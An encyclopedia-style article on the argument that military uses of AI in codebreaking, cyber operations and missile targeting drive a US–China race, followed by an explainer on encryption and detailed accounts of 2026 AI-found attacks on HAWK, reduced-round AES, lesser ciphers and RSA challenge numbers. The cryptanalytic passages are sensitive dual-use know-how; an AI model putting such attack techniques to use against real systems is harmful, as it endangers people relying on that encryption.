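# AI in codebreaking, cyber operations and missile systems, and the arms race argument

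## The argument that military uses of AI lead to a race

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for many purposes, including logistics and planning. People who expect states to race each other for advanced AI usually point to three uses: breaking encryption to read a rival's secret messages, attacking and defending computer networks, and finding, striking or intercepting targets with missiles. They argue that a state with much better AI in these fields would gain so much, and one with much worse AI would be in such danger, that no major power can risk developing the technology slowly. They nearly always have the United States and China in mind.

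The argument predates today's AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) listed missile defence, AI-guided cyber operations and the targeting of an enemy's strategic weapons among the uses that might upset the balance between great powers. Davis also quoted Russian President Vladimir Putin, who said that the nation that leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". But Davis was writing mostly about pattern-recognition software, which was good at one narrow job at a time.

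The argument is now about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, computer code and other data, and each model can then write software, summarise documents or work through mathematical problems. One example from spring 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says the model can find flaws in software and combine them without human help. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps, for example by running a program, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that agents might assist or replace human workers.

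### What kind of race

In a race dynamic, each side speeds up, or accepts more risk, because it expects its rival to do so. Two countries that invest heavily in AI for commercial reasons don't meet this definition, however fast they go. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the mechanism in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and China. He said that if two countries were neck and neck at every stage, it would "completely rationally make sense" for both to keep pushing, unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

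An arms race can start without hostile intent. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this idea in 1978, and events in 2026 illustrate it. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a help to defenders, and reported that the makers of Firefox had used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A program that finds flaws so that they can be fixed can also help attackers find them. *Chiny wbrew trendowi* (TVN24, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats that others were using as weapons.

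The word "race" can mean at least three kinds of contest. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other's, and may do so for decades without anyone winning. In a race to develop a technology, the first to make it work more or less wins. In a race to adopt a technology, both sides can obtain it and compete to put it into service.

Writers switch between these senses of "race". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor use the word in a different sense, and cites an article that counts five separate AI races between the United States and China alone. Officials are no more consistent. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (until late 2025 the Department of Defense), sent commanders a memo on AI strategy. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the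 Point* (Singh, 2026) found the phrase "the AI arms race" in a passage on system architecture, yet much of what Hegseth ordered concerns adoption. He wanted commanders to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables", and he set up a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows delivery, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

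The race to develop AI and the race to adopt it can have different winners. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee that in military history, those who adopted a technology well have tended to fare better than those who invented it first (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important front in the race, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

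### The four premises

Stripped of its examples, the case for a race rests on four premises:

1. Capability: AI changes what a state can do in the field by a large amount.
2. Lead: the gain goes to whoever is ahead, and a rival who arrives later gets much less.
3. Stakes: being behind is very costly, perhaps as costly as losing a war.
4. Opacity: neither side can check what the other has or is doing.

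The leaders of each state must choose between speeding up and holding back without knowing what their rival will choose. If the rival speeds up, a state that holds back falls behind, which would be very harmful under the stakes premise. Speeding up also looks better if the rival holds back, because it puts the state ahead and, under the lead premise, lets it gain from that lead. Both states reason this way, so both spend more and take more risks, and perhaps neither gains any ground. They might both prefer an agreement to go slowly, but opacity would undermine it, since neither could tell whether the other was complying and each would have a motive to cheat. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The strength of these incentives depends on the capability premise, because the states would have little to gain or fear if AI changed little.

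The argument also needs each of its other premises. Without the lead premise, a state would have little reason to hurry, since it could get the same benefit a year later. Without high stakes, it could accept second place, as states do in most technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts this point in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he says the United States could fall behind on stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up the difference elsewhere. And if the rivals could watch each other, each could hold back for as long as the other did. American and Soviet negotiators could count missiles, but AI progress is harder to count because, as Sarah Kreps points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. In the same volume, Jane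 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors thorough enough to verify a treaty would also learn the other side's military and economic secrets.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if going faster is less dangerous than coming second, which advocates often leave unstated. Hegseth did state it in the memo, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes, when he told commanders to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He was asking them to take more risk because of a competitor, which is the less noticed half of race dynamics. Miles Brundage, writing alongside Kreps, would reject this trade-off. He thinks competition is already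 leading companies to cut corners by squeezing outside testing of new models into days or weeks, when developers had sometimes held a model back for months. He expects the harm to grow as the models improve.

### What advocates say about each field

Advocates cite cyber operations mainly to support the premises about capability and lead. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. A state with artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks) might then find and exploit weaknesses so well that it could deliver what he called "a splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to strike back through its own networks. He presented this as a possibility that governments should plan for and did not estimate its likelihood.

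By 2026 the claims had become more concrete. Anthropic wrote that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. That weakens the idea of a single decisive victory, but it does not necessarily reduce the pressure to race, because a state whose advantage fades quickly has to use it soon or keep working to renew it.

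The stakes premise rests mostly on missiles and targeting. The worry is that AI might erode second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, which has deterred nuclear powers from attacking each other. In 2019, Davis described two ways this might happen together. Better analysis of satellite and drone imagery would help an attacker find and destroy much of an enemy's arsenal, and better missile defence would help it shoot down whatever survived. Aschenbrenner goes much further. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the smartest humans, to find the quietest submarines and deploy vast numbers of interceptors built in automated factories, so that the leading state could disarm a nuclear rival without heavy losses.

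Aschenbrenner's model for this is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and by his figures the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. If superintelligence packed a century of military progress into less than a decade, he reasons, a lead of one to three years could be worth as much, and in a very fast take-off "mere months" might be enough. The war shows what a large gap in fielded weapons can achieve, but not that a lead in software can become such a gap in months, because the coalition fought with equipment that factories had built and crews had trained on for years. He answers that robots will do the building, so his case depends on AI speeding up testing and manufacture about as much as research. Bauschard (2026) challenges this in *The Race to What?*, arguing that drones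 need minerals, factories and trained units, which a higher benchmark score does not provide.

Codebreaking mostly supports the opacity premise. A state that can read its rival's messages has good reason to hide this, and the unsuspecting rival keeps using the broken system. Each side can therefore fear a breakthrough it cannot rule out. The best-known official statement on the subject is Executive Order 14105, which President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). It restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology firms. Biden declared a national emergency over technologies that could lead to "more sophisticated weapons systems, breaking of cryptographic codes" and other military advantages. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025, according to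 *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. President Donald Trump's administration extended the emergency that August in a Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2025).

The order is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because Biden attributed the danger to advances in semiconductors, quantum information technologies and AI together. He did not single out AI as the codebreaking threat, and quantum computers are the usual worry there. Neither Aschenbrenner's chapter nor Mitre's testimony mentions codebreaking. The order also shows that a state can act on the arms race argument by holding its rival back. If what matters is the gap between two states, this works as well as speeding up its own progress.

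### Why the fields go together

The three fields differ a good deal in their engineering, and advocates group them for more political reasons, one of which is secrecy. States hide the codes they can read, the software flaws they know of and the submarines they can track. In the January memo, the Department of War (2026) also accelerated AI projects that it described only in classified annexes, so a rival must guess at them. Outsiders cannot easily measure even the public part of the contest. Singh complains that the figures on who is ahead come from companies that profit from them. Anthropic, for example, sells frontier models and also campaigns for tighter controls on chips for China. Leaders who lack facts rely on beliefs, and Mitre warned that the perception of a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology.

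A short lead may also be useful in codebreaking, cyber operations and missile systems. Anthropic predicts that when a new model reaches a new level in "autonomous targeting, vulnerability discovery, or swarm coordination", the government that controls it can field that capability "in weeks, not years". In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, put the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months and said that such a margin "really matters" for cyber capabilities.

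A state that leads in frontier models might also expect to lead in several military fields at once, because the models are general-purpose. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei pictures a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to weapons research, intelligence, strategy and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. There are early signs of the same models being used across military fields. Anthropic points to Chinese military purchases of DeepSeek's commercial models for both drone swarms and cyber attack. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking and eavesdropping service, for offensive cyber operations.

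This common source makes restraint harder, because a government cannot slow the military uses without also slowing the commercial product. Amodei faced this difficulty in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities but, as Bauschard points out, wanted democracies to slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Missiles fit the pattern least well, because their onboard computers run small, purpose-built software. Frontier models affect missiles mostly through the engineers who design them and the analysts who choose their targets.

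## What it means to break encryption

A headline about AI breaking encryption may refer to a spy service reading a rival's messages, or to a theorem about keys far longer than anyone uses. Codebreaking strengthens the case for an arms race only if it lets someone read messages, so it matters which encryption method the attack targets and what resources it requires.

### What each method protects

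Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled ciphertext. With a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key, a string of ones and zeros, which they use to scramble and unscramble messages. The usual choice is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. It protects the contents of web traffic and stored files. AES repeats the same mixing step in passes called rounds. AES-128, which uses a 128-bit key, has ten rounds.

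With a symmetric cipher, two parties who have never met must agree on a key over a line that others may be tapping. Public-key encryption solves this problem by giving each party a public key, which anyone may see, and a related private key, which stays secret. Its security depends on how hard it is to work out the private key from the public one. With RSA, an attacker would have to split a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, which involves points on a curve, and needs much shorter keys. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026).

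Browsers and messaging apps mostly use public-key methods to agree on a new symmetric key, which a cipher such as AES then uses to encrypt the conversation. An attacker who breaks the public-key step gets the symmetric key and can read the conversation, however strong AES is.

Digital signatures protect identity rather than secrecy. The owner of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A browser does this to confirm it has reached the real bank. Forged signatures can do more damage than eavesdropping. Fierce Network's *Q-Day just got closer* warns that an attacker who could forge credentials might log in to systems or compromise software updates.

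A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one, but researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large it would need to be. Mothukuri and Parizi describe how the estimate for a common size of RSA key fell from about 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) to under 1 million. Fierce Network reports that in 2026 the start-up Oratomic put the figure as low as 10,000 for a machine that uses neutral atoms. The replacement for both systems is post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. According to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, NIST published the first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

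Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, build up a simplified ML-KEM in steps. Suppose Alice wants to publish a key. She takes a public square table of numbers, A, and multiplies it by a secret list of small numbers, s. If she published the result, an attacker could recover s by solving simultaneous equations, as in school algebra. So she adds a list of small random errors, e, and publishes

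t = A·s + e

with all the arithmetic wrapping round at 3,329, as hours do at 12. The errors ruin the attacker's equations. They also throw off Alice's own calculation when she decrypts, but by so little that rounding removes the difference.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and breaking ML-KEM amounts to telling points close to the grid from points far from it. That is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in the hundreds of dimensions that ML-KEM uses. ML-DSA has a public key of the same form. To sign a message, the key's owner produces numbers that fit an equation containing both the public key and a scrambled digest of the message, which should be infeasible without knowing s.

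Lattice cryptography built on a plain table of numbers would be slow and bulky. ML-KEM fills its table with polynomials of 256 coefficients each, so the most common version, ML-KEM-768, needs only nine of them. This makes it a structured lattice, whose extra algebraic pattern speeds up the cryptography but may also help an attacker. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks so far essentially ignore the pattern. An attack that exploited it would affect many users, because Signal, iMessage, and most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. ML-DSA, which handles signatures, is spreading more slowly. Key agreement is the more urgent problem because spies can record traffic now and decrypt it later.

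### Four ways to defeat encryption

Reporters use "breaking encryption" to mean at least four things: a mathematical attack on the algorithm, exploitation of a bug in the code that runs it, a side-channel attack on the device, and theft of the key.

A mathematical attack is a way to recover keys or forge signatures faster than the algorithm's designers thought possible. It exposes every user of the algorithm, however carefully they wrote their software. Such attacks rarely succeed against established algorithms. According to Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), the last cipher to break catastrophically was RC4, which dates from 1987.

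Researchers make progress by finding a somewhat better attack than the last one, and language models have only recently begun to do this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found such attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of AES. Months earlier, in March 2026, Mothukuri and Parizi had cited a test in which 18 models scored zero against properly implemented modern ciphers, and they attributed the result to a basic limit of the models' architecture. The test was a poor guide to whether models could find better attacks, because it asked them to decrypt messages, and the best human cryptographers would also score zero if asked to decrypt AES.

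Bugs in encryption software are much more common than flaws in the algorithms. A sound algorithm gives no protection if a programmer takes its keys from a predictable source of random numbers or forgets to check a signature. AI can search for these bugs as it does in any other software. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared collections of code that other programs use for encryption. Programmers can fix these bugs with a patch and keep using the same algorithm.

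A side-channel attack uses a physical trace of the computation to find the key. Cloudflare compares this to a gate keypad where worn paint on four buttons shows which digits are in the code. Simple RSA software does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the private key, so someone who measures a smartcard's power use while it signs can work out the key from the measurements. Running time can also leak information, even when measured over a network. Programmers prevent practically all remote timing attacks by writing code that takes the same time whatever the key is.

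Power use is harder to hide, because a chip draws slightly more current when more of its bits change. The usual defence is masking, in which the software randomly splits the secret into shares, computes on each share separately and recombines them at the end. An attacker then needs many more measurements to find the signal in the noise.

AI has been useful for much longer in attacks that measure a device's power use or emissions than in mathematical attacks. The attacker obtains a device like the target, records its power use while it works with known keys, and trains a model to match the recordings to the keys. The attacker then uses the model to estimate the target's unknown key from recordings of the target. Researchers have used machine learning this way since about 2010, and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, since 2016. Mothukuri and Parizi cite work that recovered a full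 AES key from a single recording of a protected device. They say classical methods would need millions of recordings. They also cite an attack that picked up a device's electromagnetic emissions from 25 metres away, though only in a laboratory.

A misleading headline appeared in early 2023: "AI Helps Crack NIST-Recommended Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithm". The algorithm was Kyber. Three researchers, Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner, had used deep learning to extract secrets from power measurements of a masked implementation of it. Cloudflare, which had deployed Kyber around the world, published a rebuttal with two specialists in AI side-channel attacks, Lejla Batina and Stjepan Picek. They disputed the reporting but not the paper. The researchers had shown that one implementation leaked secrets, but had found no weakness in Kyber's mathematics. NIST standardised the algorithm as ML-KEM in 2024.

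Later work supports that reading. Ledger Donjon, the security team at the cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, used deep learning to break an unprotected version of ML-KEM. But the team's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* describes an attack on a masked version that used conventional statistics. So AI makes these attacks more efficient, but they don't always require it. Power attacks also require someone to take measurements on or near the device, so they are more useful to an agency that has captured a radio than to one recording traffic from an undersea cable.

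The last route is to steal the key, by hacking the server that stores it, bribing an administrator or seizing a phone. The encryption still works as designed, but the thief can read the data. A spy service may well find this easier than attacking the encryption mathematically. AI matters here only as far as it helps people break into computers or deceive their owners.

### How much work an attack takes

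The work factor is the number of operations an attack needs, usually written as a power of two. The simplest attack is to try every key. At a trillion guesses a second, 2^40 guesses take about one second and 2^64 take about 213 days. Trying all 2^128 keys of AES-128 would take about 10^19 years, or nearly a billion times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the work, so even large improvements in an attack can make no practical difference. An attack a thousand times faster than trying every AES-128 key would still take about 10^16 years.

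Patton and Schwabe used a standard tool to estimate that the best published attacks on ML-KEM-768 would take between 2^174 and 2^182 operations. Nobody has proved that a faster attack doesn't exist, for ML-KEM or for any other method in this section.

Breaking encryption can require data as well as time. Cryptographers often assume that the attacker can choose plaintexts and see how the target encrypts them under its secret key, which is called a chosen-plaintext attack. The earlier attack on AES that Anthropic's model improved on required 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Encrypting that many at a trillion a second would take the target more than a trillion years.

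A practical break is an attack that someone can run against an encryption method as people use it, or would use it. For example, researchers completely broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, in an hour on a laptop. A practical break is easy to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether it produces the right key.

A reduced-round result applies to a weakened copy of a cipher. The AES research with the 2^105 plaintexts concerned seven rounds of AES-128 instead of the full ten. Cryptographers study such copies to measure the safety margin and to develop techniques that might extend to the whole cipher. The remaining rounds are meant to prevent that, and an attack on seven rounds may be useless against ten.

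An asymptotic result describes how the number of steps in an attack grows as keys get longer. Suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^100. The two take about the same number of steps when n is near 1,000. The new attack is far faster at n = 2,048, where it takes 2^1100 steps instead of 2^2048, but far slower at n = 256, where it takes 2^800 instead of 2^256. If everyone's keys have size 256, the new attack threatens nobody, though it shows that the problem is easier than people believed.

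Anthropic's lattice result of November 2026 is asymptotic in this sense. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest standard versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The same caution applies to the open question of whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily end cryptography. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that the consequences would depend on how efficiently anyone could then solve the problems that encryption relies on.

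### Why symmetric ciphers look sturdier

Cryptographers generally trust symmetric ciphers more than public-key methods. A public-key method needs a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard to reverse without a secret shortcut. Mathematicians have found only a handful of ways to build one, using objects such as large composite numbers, elliptic curves and lattices. The shortcut depends on the mathematical structure of these objects, which an attacker may also be able to exploit. Relatively few people have studied these problems in depth, especially the newer ones, so there may well be attacks that nobody has discovered.

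The designer of a symmetric cipher doesn't need a shortcut of that kind. Anyone with the key undoes the mixing steps in reverse order, so the steps can be as messy as the designer likes. If an attack starts to come close to breaking the cipher, the designer can release a new version with more rounds or a longer key. Quantum computers would also weaken symmetric ciphers less than public-key ones. According to Mothukuri and Parizi, the best quantum attacks would cut AES-128 from 128 bits of security to 64, a loss that a 256-bit key would offset, but would cut RSA and elliptic curves to zero.

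This confidence comes from experience, not proof, and RC4 was a symmetric cipher too. Still, that experience suggests that AI is more likely to do serious damage to public-key systems. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted official warnings in December 2026, and that Google and Mozilla then announced a move away from P-256, an elliptic curve widely used in public-key cryptography.

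AES keys are usually exchanged using a public-key method, so AES can't make up for a weakness in that method. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. Many browsers already pair ML-KEM, which is based on lattices, with an elliptic curve. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic curve, so only ML-KEM would protect against an attacker who had one.

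## What AI has achieved against ciphers

In 2026 AI models found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on weakened versions of several ciphers. They also found attacks that are better, in theory, on the lattice problems behind the new post-quantum standards. None of the published attacks lets anyone read traffic that uses current encryption correctly.

The models got these results by reading the literature, proposing ideas and testing them on a computer, which at least one specialist had not expected. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) corrects the same writer's June 2025 article, *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*. The earlier article argued that a neural network cannot learn to decrypt by studying ciphertexts, because a nearly correct key gives output as random as any other wrong key, so nothing in training shows that the network is getting closer.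 That argument still holds, but the article was wrong to treat learning from ciphertexts as almost the only way AI could threaten a cipher.

### HAWK

Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme with compact keys and fast signing. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. NIST had asked for additional post-quantum signature schemes in 2022, and in May 2026 it advanced nine candidates to the third round. HAWK was the only lattice-based candidate among them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

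The same lattice can be described in many ways, some using short, tidy directions for getting from point to point and others using long, scrambled ones. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that HAWK's secret key is a tidy description of a lattice and its public key is a scrambled one of the same lattice. Scrambling the tidy description is easy, but cryptographers believe that recovering it from the scrambled one is extremely hard.

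Van Gent and Pulles (2025), two researchers at a Dutch mathematics institute, had already proved in *HAWK* that the scheme would be much easier to break if the attacker knew a nontrivial automorphism, which is a hidden way of moving the lattice exactly onto itself. Knowing one would roughly halve the scheme's security in bits. But they did not show how to find one from the public key alone.

Mythos Preview found a way. HAWK's secret key is a small table of polynomials, B, written in powers of a symbol ζ. The public key, Q, records the lengths of the directions in B and the angles between them, but not the directions themselves. Replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power and gives a second table, τ(B). Mythos looked at

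V = B^(-1)·τ(B)

which measures how much the flip changes the secret key. Calculating V directly requires B. But V also satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients anyone can work out from Q. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice, and V is one of its shortest vectors. So the attacker searches the new lattice for its shortest vectors, picks out V, and uses van Gent and Pulles's method to turn it into a key that signs as well as the original.

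The new attack is faster because it works in fewer dimensions, and the work needed to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. HAWK's designers had calculated that an attack on HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes they proposed for use, would have to work in blocks of 452 dimensions, but the new attack needs only 257. Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that this reduces the number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2^150 to at most 2^108, and a HAWK-1024 key from 2^288 to at most 2^182. The designers' less cautious method of estimating gives new figures of about 2^81 and 2^147, close to the halving that Anthropic announced. Even 2^81 operations would take about 77,000 years at a trillion operations per second.

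Anthropic demonstrated the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge and never proposed for use. Anthropic gives the work factor as 2^38, down from 2^64. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* points out that this pair does not appear in the technical paper, which has 2^62 falling to 2^38 under one way of counting and 2^74 falling to 2^52 under another. The discrepancy matters little, because the program recovered keys within a few hours on a single server.

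Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, and the computing cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another took it up and made it work.

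HAWK's designers helped verify the result and then withdrew the scheme. According to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), NIST's status page recorded the withdrawal before the end of July. The designers could have restored the lost security with bigger keys, but that would have removed most of the reason for choosing HAWK. The attack does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, or to ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

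An anonymous preprint dated 17 July describes a different attack on HAWK from the one Anthropic's model found. Hengyi Luo later told a NIST mailing list that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance. This attack is weaker, since it needs 385 dimensions for HAWK-512. It still counts against the lead premise, because two companies' models found serious weaknesses in the same scheme within weeks of each other.

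### Seven rounds of AES

On the same day, Anthropic published its improved attack on seven-round AES-128. It builds on a 2013 meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker does part of the work in advance and stores the results in a huge table.

The attacker concentrates on four rounds in the middle of the cipher. Suppose 256 blocks of data enter these rounds, identical except for one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values. The attacker looks at the same byte of each output block, giving a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible sequences of this length, but researchers showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, whatever the key. Later work greatly reduced the number that an attacker has to store. The attacker can calculate these sequences without knowing the key and put them in the table.

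Next, the attacker obtains real ciphertexts and guesses the few key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds. The resulting sequence will be in the table if the guess is right and almost certainly won't be if it is wrong. The 2013 attack required guessing nine bytes, and each byte fewer makes the search 256 times shorter.

Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir removed one guess in 2010. They noticed that a certain key byte only changed the order of the sequence, so they stored only how often each value occurred. Mythos Preview removed another guess at the other end of the four rounds, where the unknown byte acts through the S-box, the substitution table that AES uses in every round. The S-box is defined by a formula that inverts a number in a special 256-element arithmetic and then applies a simpler transformation. Mythos used this formula to build ratios in which the unknown byte cancels out. It called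 the method a Möbius Bridge, after a family of transformations that includes inversion.

Calculating the ratios in the obvious way takes as much computation as the method saves, so Mythos also found several shortcuts. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini put the final running time between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, compared with 2^99 before, which makes the new attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts.

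The attack remains impractical because it still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and faster calculation doesn't help an attacker who has to wait for them. When Nasr and Carlini balanced data, time and memory more evenly, the total was about 2^96.3 compared with 2^99, roughly a 6.5-fold improvement. The new work does not change the best attacks on all ten rounds, which are only about two bits better than trying every key.

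People played a small but not trivial part in the discovery. A researcher built the software that let Mythos pose hypotheses and run experiments, and chose AES as the target. At first Mythos kept concluding that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try, and Mythos rewrote its own set-up to look for new ideas. After that it needed only occasional messages telling it to aim higher or to stop changing the target. Mythos found the Möbius Bridge after about three days, and a few more days of refinement produced the published attack, again for about $100,000.

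### Less famous ciphers

Flaws in AES are hard to find because researchers have studied it for a quarter of a century. Anthropic's follow-up experiments had more success against ciphers that had received less attention. The clearest case is LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, about a billion, and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack does not reach the full 24 rounds. Anthropic called this work preliminary and had not yet settled how many plaintexts the attack needs or why some keys are harder to recover. Mythos also recovered keys from 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, and improved attacks on three other designs, including the SHA-1 hash function, by less than a factor of ten.

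Anthropic chose to report these cases. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), which academics at three universities built with Anthropic staff, is a more systematic test. It has 191 tasks, most of them based on entries in NIST's past competitions. The model receives an algorithm's source code and must write a program that recovers a key, forges a message or breaks the algorithm in some other defined way. A separate program holds the secrets and reruns the attack with fresh random values, so the model gets no credit for a plausible argument without a working attack.

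People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the algorithms. The five models tested broke between 65 and 86 percent of these. Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke the most, 42, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, broke the fewest, 32. Because a model may remember a published attack, Fluri and colleagues checked the records of the successful runs. In many cases the model had found a different flaw or a variant of the known attack, which suggests that it was not just recalling what had been published.

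The other 142 algorithms had no known practical attack. The models broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength, along with 24 to 61 weakened versions. Two models independently found that two queries are enough to recover the 128-bit key of SpoC, an unsuccessful entry in NIST's competition for lightweight encryption. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an early post-quantum candidate. Neither flaw seems to have been known before.

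Some of the other successes are less impressive. A few designs had incomplete specifications, which left weaknesses in the code that the models exploited. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to help choose the settings for many of the weakened versions, and it sometimes accidentally introduced flaws that the tested models then found. The models have made little headway on the hardest tasks, such as seven-round AES.

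SpoC and KINDI never became standards, so breaking them exposes no one's messages. But many products contain ciphers that have had even less review. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* argues that the greatest danger is in proprietary ciphers in industrial and defence equipment, and in national algorithms outside the main standards bodies. An intelligence agency might gain more from breaking these than from another small advance on AES. The public results make this plausible, though none is an attack on a military cipher in use.

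### RSA

With RSA, AI has mostly helped people run known methods faster. The number field sieve is the best general method of factoring a key on ordinary computers. The company RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers in 1991, and researchers have used them to measure progress since.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to Lu's technical account, summarised in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), Cognition's Devin agents helped to move the sieve onto graphics chips and tune it. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* had at first reported that Lu apparently used no AI. The job took about two weeks and about $414,000 of computing. Lu estimates that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth of what it would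 have with the best earlier public methods, and stresses that the algorithm is not new.

Later that month Steve Weis of Anthropic, who had also worked on the HAWK attack, factored the 896-bit challenge number with help from Claude, using up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), Weis said the result does not affect RSA-2048, the usual key size today.

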